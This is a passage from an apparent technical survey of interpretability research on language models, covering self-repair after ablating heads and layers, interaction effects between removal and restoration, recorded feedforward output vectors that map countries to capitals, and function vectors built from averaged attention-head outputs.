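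At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response, and almost all of that response came from the feedforward layers. On average, the repair was incomplete at every layer after layer 13.

If another attention layer takes over after the ablation, the answer depends on the ablated layer's contribution and the model has a second source for it. If a feedforward layer instead stops erasing that contribution, most of it never reached the answer in the intact model. Both changes make the total effect small, so we can't use the 70% figure to determine how much backup the model has.

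McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout, an early explanation for backup heads, as a requirement, because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour models that still work without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

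self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of The Pile, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, even in the last layer, where no later attention or feedforward layer could compensate.

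The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. It ranged from almost none to more than the loss, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

### Three proposed causes

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair to the final layer norm, which divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, because the output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The new divisor S′ is then smaller, and every remaining contribution to the logit grows. With no attention or feedforward layers after the head, the change is

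change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component changes its output.

The replacement vector affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication, since they had to cap the figure for each token between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

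Another part of the compensation comes from a few neurons that perform erasure. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final feedforward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

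Their third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, is more speculative. It proposes that many components each reduce whatever error remains in the model's current guess, instead of performing a fixed step in a longer computation. If one head fails to copy the name, a later head corrects the error. To support this, they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. But they had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't show self-repair, so the hypothesis may apply to only some components.

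Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter much more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. That is reasonable for deciding only whether a component belongs in the circuit, but self-repair can more easily distort rankings. With 70% repair, a head that contributes 3 appears to contribute 0.9 and ranks below an unrepaired head that contributes 1.

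### Self-repair in newer models

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in ordinary runs of newer models, without ablation. The study compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. If the two outputs are equally long, this means the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

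To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output often switched to pointing in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes never occur in normal use, and that the replacement may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

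GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the cancelling pattern. Many ablation studies use GPT-2, so their estimates of what happens after an ablation may not carry over to newer model families. But the study measured the directions of vectors, not the logits of correct answers, so its results don't show how much of an answer newer models recover.

### Interaction effects

The difference between removal and restoration can itself be measured. Let Y be the logit difference, x the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, and let Y_A(x, A(x′)) be the result on x when component A has its output from x′. Then

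removal effect = Y(x) − Y_A(x, A(x′))

restoration effect = Y_A(x′, A(x)) − Y(x′)

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

Both effects are positive when the component helps. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the earlier table, each head's interaction is 0 − 4 = −4 when the model takes the larger number and 4 − 0 = 4 when it takes the smaller one.

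Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three factors limit its size when the later computation is smooth:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in A's output‖ × ‖change in what bypasses A‖ × greatest curvature of the later computation

The rest of the stream, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer, bypasses A. If the later computation is linear, or linear plus a constant, its curvature is 0, so removal and restoration give the same number. Otherwise, the interaction can grow as the clean and corrupted outputs move apart. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the replacement for six heads from the clean output to the corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

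They also ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration and correlated the two rankings.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

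The two rows for indirect object identification make the fairest comparison, because only the corrupted prompt differs. The rankings are almost the same when the names are swapped, but quite different when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. The correlation with three unrelated names fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation for years fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

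With three unrelated names, each ranking misses a different group of heads. The name mover that ranks first by restoration recovers 2.575 of the logit difference, but removing it reduces the difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth by removal. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them does by restoration, presumably because their outputs are of little use unless other heads are also working normally.

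A negative interaction doesn't prove self-repair, however. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they weren't compensating for the name movers' absence. Another backup head did compensate, although its own interaction was close to zero. Its removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed.

### Changing several components together

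Finding such a head requires ablating it together with the name movers, because single ablations can't show how components depend on each other. For two components,

effect of removing A and B = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction

When the model takes the larger of two numbers, removing either component alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 4, so the single effects add up to 0 instead of 4. When it takes the smaller, removing either component alone causes a loss of 4, and so does removing both, so the single effects add up to 8 instead of 4. Adding up single effects therefore underestimates the loss when components can replace each other and overestimates it when they depend on each other.

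The cross-interaction can be large enough to make a bigger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. On 1,000 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. So some of the damage from ablating the circuit comes from the remaining heads, and the 4.75 drop doesn't measure what the circuit contributes by itself.

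Measuring every interaction is impossible in practice. Even the 26 circuit heads form 67,108,837 groups of two or more, each with its own interaction term. Researchers found the backup heads by ablating together the heads they already suspected of copying the name, rather than by searching through the groups.

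## A recorded feedforward output that turns countries into capitals

The experiments so far removed a component's output or restored it on prompts for the same task. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues instead recorded a single feedforward output while GPT-2 medium was naming the capital of Poland, and inserted it into prompts unrelated to capitals. If the model then turned "China" into "Beijing", the recorded vector would seem to encode the mapping from a country to its capital.

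The idea comes from older word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which introduced the word2vec method, gave every word one fixed vector and found that Paris − France + Italy is close to Rome. The difference Paris − France works as a vector for "capital of" that one can add to other countries. Merullo and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model does something similar while computing its answer, despite its many non-linear layers.

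### From Poland to Warsaw

They started from the early decoding described above, where the top token in GPT-2 medium changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at layer 19. They divide the process into three stages. During argument formation, the subject of the question rises to become the top token. During function application, the answer abruptly replaces it, and during saturation, the answer remains the top token until the last layer.

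They looked for these stages in six models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion, on three tasks:

- naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories
- capitalising a colour word, such as "brown" to "Brown"
- putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense

The second task came about by accident. Merullo and colleagues were studying puzzles about coloured objects, and noticed that the model had to copy the format of the example answer, "Silver" with a capital S. In most models and tasks, the reciprocal ranks of the subject and the answer crossed in an X shape, about two thirds of the way through the layers. (The plots include only prompts that the model answered correctly.)

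Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the early decoding without an example in the prompt, using 225 sentences such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". In GPT-2 small, the country became visible at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10, so the first two stages appeared again.

In GPT-2 medium, the capital overtook the country at layer 15 instead of layer 19, so the layer seems to depend on the prompt. The saturation stage turned out to be a product of the metric. With zero, one or two examples in the prompt, the probability of the right capital fell in the final layers, but a plot of ranks doesn't show the drop as long as the capital remains near the top.

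### Recording the vector and inserting it

Let x̃ be the stream at layer 19 after the attention heads have added their outputs but before the feedforward layer has. The recorded vector is the feedforward layer's output on the Poland prompt:

o = FFN₁₉(x̃)

Decoding x̃ gives "Poland", and decoding x̃ + o gives "Warsaw". We call a recorded output like o an output vector. Merullo and colleagues call it an o vector and name this one o_city. They recorded two more the same way, one for changing "brown" to "Brown" and one for changing "abolish" to "abolished".

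To test o_city, the researchers needed prompts that made a country the top token in the residual stream without hinting at capitals. They used repeated strings of three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the intact model continues with "China". They then replaced the feedforward output of each layer from 18 to 23 with o_city and let everything else run as usual. In the "China" example, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

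Over all countries, the right capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd. For verbs, the right past tense rose from about 7th to 3rd. The last column of the table gives the failure rate on a second set of words, unlike those in the original task: US states, words that aren't colours, and irregular verbs.

| Task | Place of right answer, intact model | Right answer first, with vector | No real effect | No real effect, second set |
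|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 10th | 21.3% | 37% | 20% |
| Capitalising | 5th | 53.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Past tense | 7th | 7.8% | 19% | 22% |

The places are mean reciprocal ranks turned back into ranks, so a mean of 1/3 doesn't mean that a typical capital came third. If 21.3% of capitals came first, the others must have had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.15, which corresponds to a place between 6th and 7th. For verbs, the mean was also 1/3 but only 7.8% came first, so the rest must have averaged about 0.28, or between 3rd and 4th. o_city therefore put the right capital first for some countries and did little for many others, while the past-tense vector more often brought the right verb close to first place without getting it there.

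The vector gives the right capital about one time in five and has no real effect more than a third of the time, so Merullo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the vectors "consistently apply the expected functions" whatever the context and the subject. They suggest that GPT-2 medium never firmly learned some of the capitals, because the list includes many rarely mentioned countries and territories. The lower failure rate for US states fits this explanation. Counting only the countries whose capital the model gives correctly when prompted would test it.

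When the vector failed, the country usually remained the top token, but sometimes another city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. This suggests that o_city favours cities in general. Since the vector is the same for every country, it can't by itself select Beijing for China. But on prompts made of random words, the intact model already ranked the right capital about 10th out of some 50,000 tokens. Having "China" as the top token apparently brings "Beijing" close to the top as well, so the vector may have needed to raise it only a few places.

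How well the vector works also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. The capitalised word "Purple" consists of two tokens, "Pur" and "ple", so the vector has to lead from "purple" to "Pur", a fragment that many other words share. The vector worked clearly worse on 100 words whose capitalised form is several tokens than on 100 words whose capitalised form is one.

Merullo and colleagues also recorded vectors from the same prompts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Capitalising words worked very well, but the effect on past tense was weaker and the effect on capital cities was barely positive. The researchers point out that the right layers differ between models and that choosing them for GPT-2 medium had required manual analysis. That may explain the difference between the models, but the evidence for the capital-city result still comes mainly from one model.

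They also inserted o_city into real questions without an example. When asked for the capital of Poland this way, GPT-2 medium answers "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", which doesn't count as correct because the first token is "The". Replacing the feedforward outputs of layers 19 to 23 with o_city raised the share of questions answered directly with the capital from 5.6% to 33.0%. The vector can therefore help steer a model, but these questions ask for a capital, so the model already has the relation from the prompt.

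### Recalled answers and copied answers

Merullo and colleagues tested whether models need their late feedforward layers for every answer or only for answers that aren't in the prompt. They compared a recall version of each task, in which the model has to supply an answer that is absent from the prompt, with a copying version, in which the prompt contains the answer. To make the copying version for capitals, they added the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" before the question. For colours, they only changed the example answer from "Silver" to "silver", so that the right answer became "brown", a word in the prompt.

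Early decoding gives a different result in the copying version of the Poland prompt, where "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 16 and "Poland" never does. Merullo and colleagues then zero-ablated a growing group of feedforward layers, starting at the top of the model and working down. Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 feedforward layers, which together hold 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy on the colour task by 17 percentage points in the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, in the recall version. The other models and the capitals task showed the same trend.

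The copying version is a good control for general damage. Zeroing 24 layers also removes their average outputs, which might have left the model unable to answer anything. The model could still copy, however, so the large drop in the recall version must have a more specific cause.

"Recall" is a loose name for the colour task, though. The model has to turn "brown" into "Brown", which takes knowledge of spelling but not of facts about the world, so the 73 points measure the loss of a transformation. In the capitals task, the recall version does test facts, but Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the copying version is much easier, because the prompt states the answer.

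The removal also doesn't show whether feedforward layers matter more for recall than attention heads at the same depth, because it left the attention heads in place. Merullo and colleagues propose that feedforward layers recall facts while attention copies from the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) complicates this by identifying individual attention heads that consistently promote the memorised answer when the prompt gives a different one.

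### Deletion and insertion in one replacement

Like any replacement, overwriting the six feedforward outputs combines deletion with insertion, and a comparison with the intact model measures both together:

P(vector) − P(intact) = [P(zeros) − P(intact)] + [P(vector) − P(zeros)]

The first bracket is the effect of deleting the layers' own outputs, and the second is the effect of then inserting the vector. If late feedforward layers normally make the right capital less likely, deleting their outputs would make it more likely, and we would wrongly attribute that gain to the vector.

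Lv and colleagues approximated each feedforward output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector b that is the same for every prompt. In the last layer, b tends to move the stream away from the right answer and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. In GPT-2 small, subtracting b without inserting a capital vector raised the probability of the right capital from 15.5% to 25.9%.

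The last layer of GPT-2 medium, layer 23, is one of the six that Merullo and colleagues overwrote. There too, b points from the capital towards the average token. Lv and colleagues studied prompts about capitals, but they call their account of the last layer anecdotal because they could test it only on GPT-2 models. So we can't say how much of the rise from 10th to 3rd place comes from deletion, but it could be a noticeable share.

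The same doubt applies to the questions without an example. On the Poland question, the decoded top token was "Poland" from layer 18 to layer 22 and changed to "The" only at layer 23. Overwriting layer 23's feedforward output may have been enough to prevent that change. But that alone would probably have left "Poland" as the top token, so the inserted vector probably helped produce the capital.

Merullo and colleagues report enough about capitalising to separate the two effects. They overwrote the top third of the feedforward layers in GPT-2 medium on the recall version of the colour task.

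| Top third of feedforward layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 41% |
| Removed | 4.5% |
| Replaced with the vector | 29.5% |
| Replaced with the vector, sign reversed | 0% |

In percentage points, the equation is −11.5 = −36.5 + 25. Deletion removes 36.5 points and insertion restores 25 of them, or 68%. (Merullo and colleagues give 72%, which is 29.5 divided by 41, because they include the 4.5% that the model scored without the layers.) This is better evidence than the rise in rank on random words, because deletion clearly hurts performance here, which makes the gain from insertion easier to see.

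The reversed vector is as long as the original, so the gain doesn't come from adding just any vector of that length. But the reversed vector isn't a neutral comparison, because it should push towards lower case and so reduce accuracy. In the copying version, where the right answer is in lower case, both vectors reduced accuracy and the original reduced it more, as we would expect if the original pushes towards capital letters.

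Some of the 25 points may still have nothing to do with capital letters. Removing the layers also removes their average outputs, and any output recorded from one of these layers, even on a prompt about the weather, might restore part of that average. The reversed vector can't rule this out, because it reverses the average too. A vector recorded from the same layer on an unrelated prompt would be a better test.

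For the random-word prompts, Merullo and colleagues mainly compared the results with those of the intact model. They did not compare o_city with random vectors of equal length or with zeros in the same six layers (a later section discusses how to choose such comparisons). The 21.3% is therefore good evidence that the replacement can produce capitals, but weaker evidence that this particular vector is the reason.

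Merullo and colleagues treated the choice of layers as a setting to adjust and picked layers 18 to 23 because replacing their outputs gave good results, so the success rates are for a favourable setting. When they replaced the output of only one layer, the right answer rose in the ranking but did not reach the top, and the average gain was about the same whichever of the six layers they chose. They take this to mean that the model moves towards the answer gradually, with several layers pushing in a similar direction.

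That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. On the original prompt, the model added o_city once, at layer 19, and the other five layers added their own outputs. The intervention adds o_city six times. A vector that points in roughly the right direction may be too weak to change the answer when added once but strong enough when added six times, whether or not the model normally works this way.

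### What attention contributes before the feedforward layer

The term "function application" implies that the feedforward layer receives a country and produces a capital. Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, part of this work happens earlier. They used path patching, replacing each attention head's output with its average over all their prompts, to look for heads with a strong direct effect on the answer. They found two, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, that attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position.

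The head in layer 9 does more than copy, because its weights already contain part of the map from countries to capitals. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the stream at the country's position by the head's output weights and decoded the result, the right capital was among the top five tokens. Some capitals came out even when they used the vector for the country's name before any layer had processed it. The layer 9 head was inactive on a task about which company developed a product, while the head in layer 10 was active on both tasks.

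The layer-10 feedforward layer then moves the capital ahead of the country. But decoding its output by itself gives both words a probability of about 0. The output is nearly at right angles to both tokens' rows in the final matrix, with cosine similarities of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital. A researcher who decoded only this output would conclude that the layer has nothing to do with capitals. Lv and colleagues therefore warn against using early decoding on single components' outputs.

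They instead compared the layer's output with the direction from the country's row to the capital's row. Within the plane that contains the two rows, the full output had a cosine similarity of 0.361 with this direction, and its constant part b had 0.946. In GPT-2 medium, the constant part at layer 15 had a similarity of 0.661.

This is the best later support for Merullo and colleagues' account, because it locates a part of the feedforward output that is the same for every country and moves the stream from countries towards capitals. But most of the layer's output lies outside the plane, and high similarities are easier to reach in a plane than in the full space: a random direction in the plane would score 0.946 or more for a given country about one time in ten. Also, b is only part of the feedforward output, whereas an output vector is the whole output on one prompt, including whatever is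 specific to Poland.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a similar division for prompts such as "plays the sport of". Some attention heads respond to the subject, others to the relation, and some to both, and the right answer scores highest because their contributions to it add up. If capitals work the same way, o_city may be only one of several terms that favour the answer. Merullo and colleagues changed the wording of their study slightly in this direction. They wrote in the abstract of the first version that feedforward networks apply the update, and in the 2024 version that feedforward networks typically apply it.

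*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) nevertheless builds on the stronger reading. It describes o_city as a vector that captures the function from country to capital, and develops a mathematical theory of how a transformer could extract such a vector from its prompt. The theory can show that this mechanism is possible, but finding out whether GPT-2 medium uses it requires experiments.

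### One-to-one relations

Merullo and colleagues tested six further tasks in GPT-2 medium and found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as capitalising words and forming the past tense.

| Task | Type | Accuracy | Subject rises before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to broader kind | many-to-many | 30.4% | no |
| Person to nationality | many-to-one | 73.2% | no |
| Country to official language | many-to-many | 71.2% | no |
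| Adjective to its opposite with "un-" | one-to-one | 12.0% | yes |
| Verb to third person | one-to-one | 22.4% | yes |
| Noun to plural | one-to-one | 51.6% | only sometimes |

The last column comes from early decoding. The claim about one-to-one relations depends on whether the subject becomes the top token decoded from the residual stream at the last position, because Merullo and colleagues did not record an output vector for these tasks and insert it elsewhere. Noun plurals, which are one-to-one, mostly failed even this decoding test.

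The subject may also be missing from the last position for a reason that has little to do with the type of relation. Merullo and colleagues speculate that a model sometimes computes facts about a subject at the subject's own position, before attention copies anything to the end of the prompt. If GPT-2 medium computes "French" while processing "Balzac", attention can copy the nationality directly, and "Balzac" need not appear at the last position. Testing whether a fixed vector works for nationalities would require recording an output vector when the model turns "Balzac" into "French", then inserting it while the model processes a sequence of random words in which another name repeats.

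Researchers have tested the arithmetic in larger models too, though not with this experiment. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took the hidden states of Llama-2-7b for single words and computed sums such as Athens − Greece + China. With the raw hidden states, the nearest word was the right one in 47% of cases. This rose to 80% after they multiplied the states by the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, which suppresses information about spelling, for instance. On capital cities, the arithmetic then did as well as the model itself with five examples in the prompt. Several many-to-one relations failed, as Merullo and colleagues would predict, but so did some simple grammatical ones. (The nearest word had to come from the task's own word list, so the test is easier than predicting the next token.)

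Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, studied six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters and prompts with five examples each. They reduced the residual stream to the 30 directions in which it varies most. Along each direction, they tried to predict the value at the answer word from the values at the question word and at the separator between them:

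answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

Along the best three directions, the formula explained 89% to 99% of the variance for capitals, compared with 1% to 2% for shuffled answers. This comparison doesn't show that the formula captures the relation, because neighbouring words in a prompt may have similar values for other reasons, such as their position, and shuffling destroys that similarity too. The fit was just as good for athletes and their sports, at 94% to 99%, although many athletes share a sport. Either simple arithmetic isn't limited to one-to-one relations, or the fit measures something else.

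Their second experiment does include a control of equal size. In four of the models, they changed the stream at the last separator in five middle layers, either along the three best-fitting directions or by the same amount along the three worst. On capitals, changes along the best-fitting directions altered the model's answer on 72% to 100% of prompts, compared with 0% to 25% for the worst, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. But they counted any change of answer, whereas Merullo and colleagues had counted right answers, and it is much easier to change a model's answer than to make it name the right capital.

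A more flexible form of arithmetic may fit more relations. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) approximate the step from subject s to object by Ws + b, with a separate matrix W and vector b for each relation. Adding an output vector is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. A general W can also map different subjects to the same object, as many-to-one relations require. The researchers found that the approximation works well for a variety of factual, commonsense and linguistic relations, but doesn't capture many others that the model handles accurately.

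## Average attention outputs that make a model perform a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) averages each attention head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, whereas Merullo and colleagues recorded one feedforward layer's output on one prompt. The paper then adds up the averages of a few heads and calls the sum a function vector. Adding the vector for antonyms to GPT-J's residual stream often made the model answer a word with its opposite, although the prompt contained no examples.

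They looked at attention heads because information from the examples can reach the last token, where the model answers, only through attention. In a preliminary experiment, they had averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over antonym prompts and added this average at layer 12 to prompts without examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time, which showed that information about the task reaches the last token.

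### Choosing the heads

Each prompt for a task contains ten example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and then a query. Let aⱼ(p) be the output of head j at the last token of prompt p. The method has five steps:

1. Average each head's output over prompts for task t that the model answers correctly. Call this average āⱼ(t).
2. Make corrupted prompts p′ by shuffling the example answers, so that "France" might come with "Tokyo". The examples still show the format and the kind of answer, but no longer the relation.
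3. Run the model on p′ with head j's output replaced by āⱼ(t), and measure the gain in the probability of the right answer y: P(y | p′, aⱼ replaced with āⱼ(t)) − P(y | p′). This is the head's indirect effect on that prompt.
4. Average the gain over all corrupted prompts and all tasks. This is the head's average indirect effect.
5. Take the set H of heads with the largest average indirect effects and add up their averages for the task:

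v(t) = sum of āⱼ(t) over the heads j in H

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 100 clean and 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks, and kept 10 of the 448 heads. For Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 of the 5,120 heads. The set H is the same for every task, so the vectors for capitals and antonyms differ only in the averages used.

Single heads have small effects. The best head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average, and the best head in Llama 2 70B by about 0.037. The selected heads attend mostly to the example answers.

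### Replacement in the selection, addition in the test

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues add v(t) to the residual stream at the last token after one layer, which changes it from h to h + v(t). They don't replace any head's output. They add all ten averages at the same layer, which in GPT-J is layer 9, even though one of the ten heads is in layer 24.

A successful test therefore doesn't confirm the role of each head. If only three of the ten averages made the model perform the task and the other seven did nothing, the sum would work just as well. The selection does provide evidence about single heads, but only about how much each one helps the model answer shuffled prompts correctly. Because it uses an average over 18 tasks, it can also include heads that do nothing for a particular task. Todd and colleagues also varied the number of heads in the sum and found that accuracy levelled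 off at around ten for most tasks. Leaving out one head at a time would test more directly whether each of the ten contributes.

The change of layer seems to matter less. Adding each head's average at its own layer instead gave results for GPT-J that were about as good on most of the six tasks tested. The results were worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

The averages also include whatever a head outputs on every prompt, whatever the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removes this part by subtracting each head's average over ordinary text from its average over task prompts. The method then ranks the heads by the length of the difference and adds up the differences. It doesn't need patching to find the heads, but a long difference doesn't by itself show that a head affects the answer.

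### Accuracy with and without examples

The main results from 2023 are averages over six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English to French, putting verbs in the past tense and making nouns plural. The vector was added about a third of the way through each model.

| Model | Added to the stream | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
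| GPT-J | average of the whole stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | nothing | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples. The 57.5% is therefore GPT-J's accuracy with the vector on those queries, not on the whole task. They repeated the test on GPT-J without this filter and got similar results.

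The last column is the better evidence because its prompts contain no examples, so the vector has to supply the task by itself. Shuffled prompts still contain answers of the right kind, and the selection used the same type of prompt.

That column also shows the largest gap between the function vector and the average of the whole stream. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, because the function vector was inserted at layer 9, while the stream average achieved its 24.3% success on antonyms at layer 12.

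GPT-J reached 83.2% on capitals without examples. Merullo and colleagues' output vector had barely any effect on capitals in the same model, though they didn't limit the test to countries whose capital the model knew. Results varied a lot between tasks, and GPT-J reached only 19.7% on the past tense. The vectors also worked in other prompt formats, including ordinary sentences.

### Why a function vector isn't a simple offset

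Function vectors work best in early and middle layers. Their effect falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model, and the drop is sharpest in the largest models. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers non-linear computation in later layers. If the vector instead raised the right answer's logit directly, it should work just as well at the end of the model, where no such computation remains. Output vectors, by contrast, work best in late layers.

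Another possible cause is that the residual stream's norm often grows with depth, so the same vector makes up a smaller part of the stream in later layers. That could explain a gradual decline, but it is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop.

Adding one fixed vector also cannot turn each word in a pair of antonyms into the other. Suppose adding v turned the vector for "big", w, into the vector for "small", w′, and also did the reverse. Then w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w, which gives v = 0, so the two words would need to have the same vector.

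The argument still holds if the sum only has to be closer to the right word than to the original one. For "big", v · (w′ − w) must then be greater than half the squared distance between the two words, and for "small" it must be less than minus that amount. No vector can meet both conditions, so the later layers must respond to the antonym vector differently depending on the word.

Todd and colleagues found the same with sequences that loop. With the vector for "next item", GPT-J output "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without it, the model repeated the query.

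### Rebuilding the vector from its words

When Todd and colleagues decoded the function vectors with the model's final matrix, most gave words of the right kind. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", while the one for French translation gave nonsense. A function vector may therefore simply favour a set of possible answers, and the query may determine which of them the model gives.

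To test this, they used optimisation to find new vectors that decode to the same probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens or for the whole vocabulary. They then added these vectors to GPT-J's hidden states as it processed prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
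| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four tasks, vectors rebuilt from the top 100 tokens were nearly useless, so the original vectors must contain more than a preference for a few likely answers. The main exception was the capitals task, where the rebuilt vector kept 70% of the original's accuracy, although results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 18.5 points). Much of the effect on capitals might therefore come from favouring city names.

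The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's stream has 4,096 coordinates and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the probabilities of all tokens determine the vector except for its length and any constant added to every coordinate, which layer norm removes before decoding. The lower accuracy in this column may therefore come from a difference in length or from small errors in the fit, rather than from information that the vocabulary can't express.

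The changes on single queries are better evidence. For South Africa, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7, which multiplies its probability by about 110. It raised "London" by only 1.3 and "Moscow" by 1.1, so the effect depends on the country and isn't just a general preference for capitals. But it also raised "Johannesburg" by 4.2 and "Durban" by 4.0, which aren't capitals. The vector may trigger something closer to "a city in this country" than "the capital of this country".

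### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors combine. For a prompt that lists several countries, they built a vector for "give the capital of the last one" from three others:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

They compared this composed vector with one recorded directly from examples of the combined task. These figures include all queries, even those the model could not answer when given examples.

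| Task on the last item | Model | Ten examples | Recorded vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capital | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Capital | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| French translation | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| French translation | Llama 2 13B | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| French translation | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

For capitals, composition does better than prompting with ten examples in GPT-J and Llama 2 70B but clearly fails in Llama 2 13B. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model selects an item and transforms it using separate mechanisms. If so, it is unclear why the 13B model differs from both a smaller and a larger one.

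### Overwriting the whole stream

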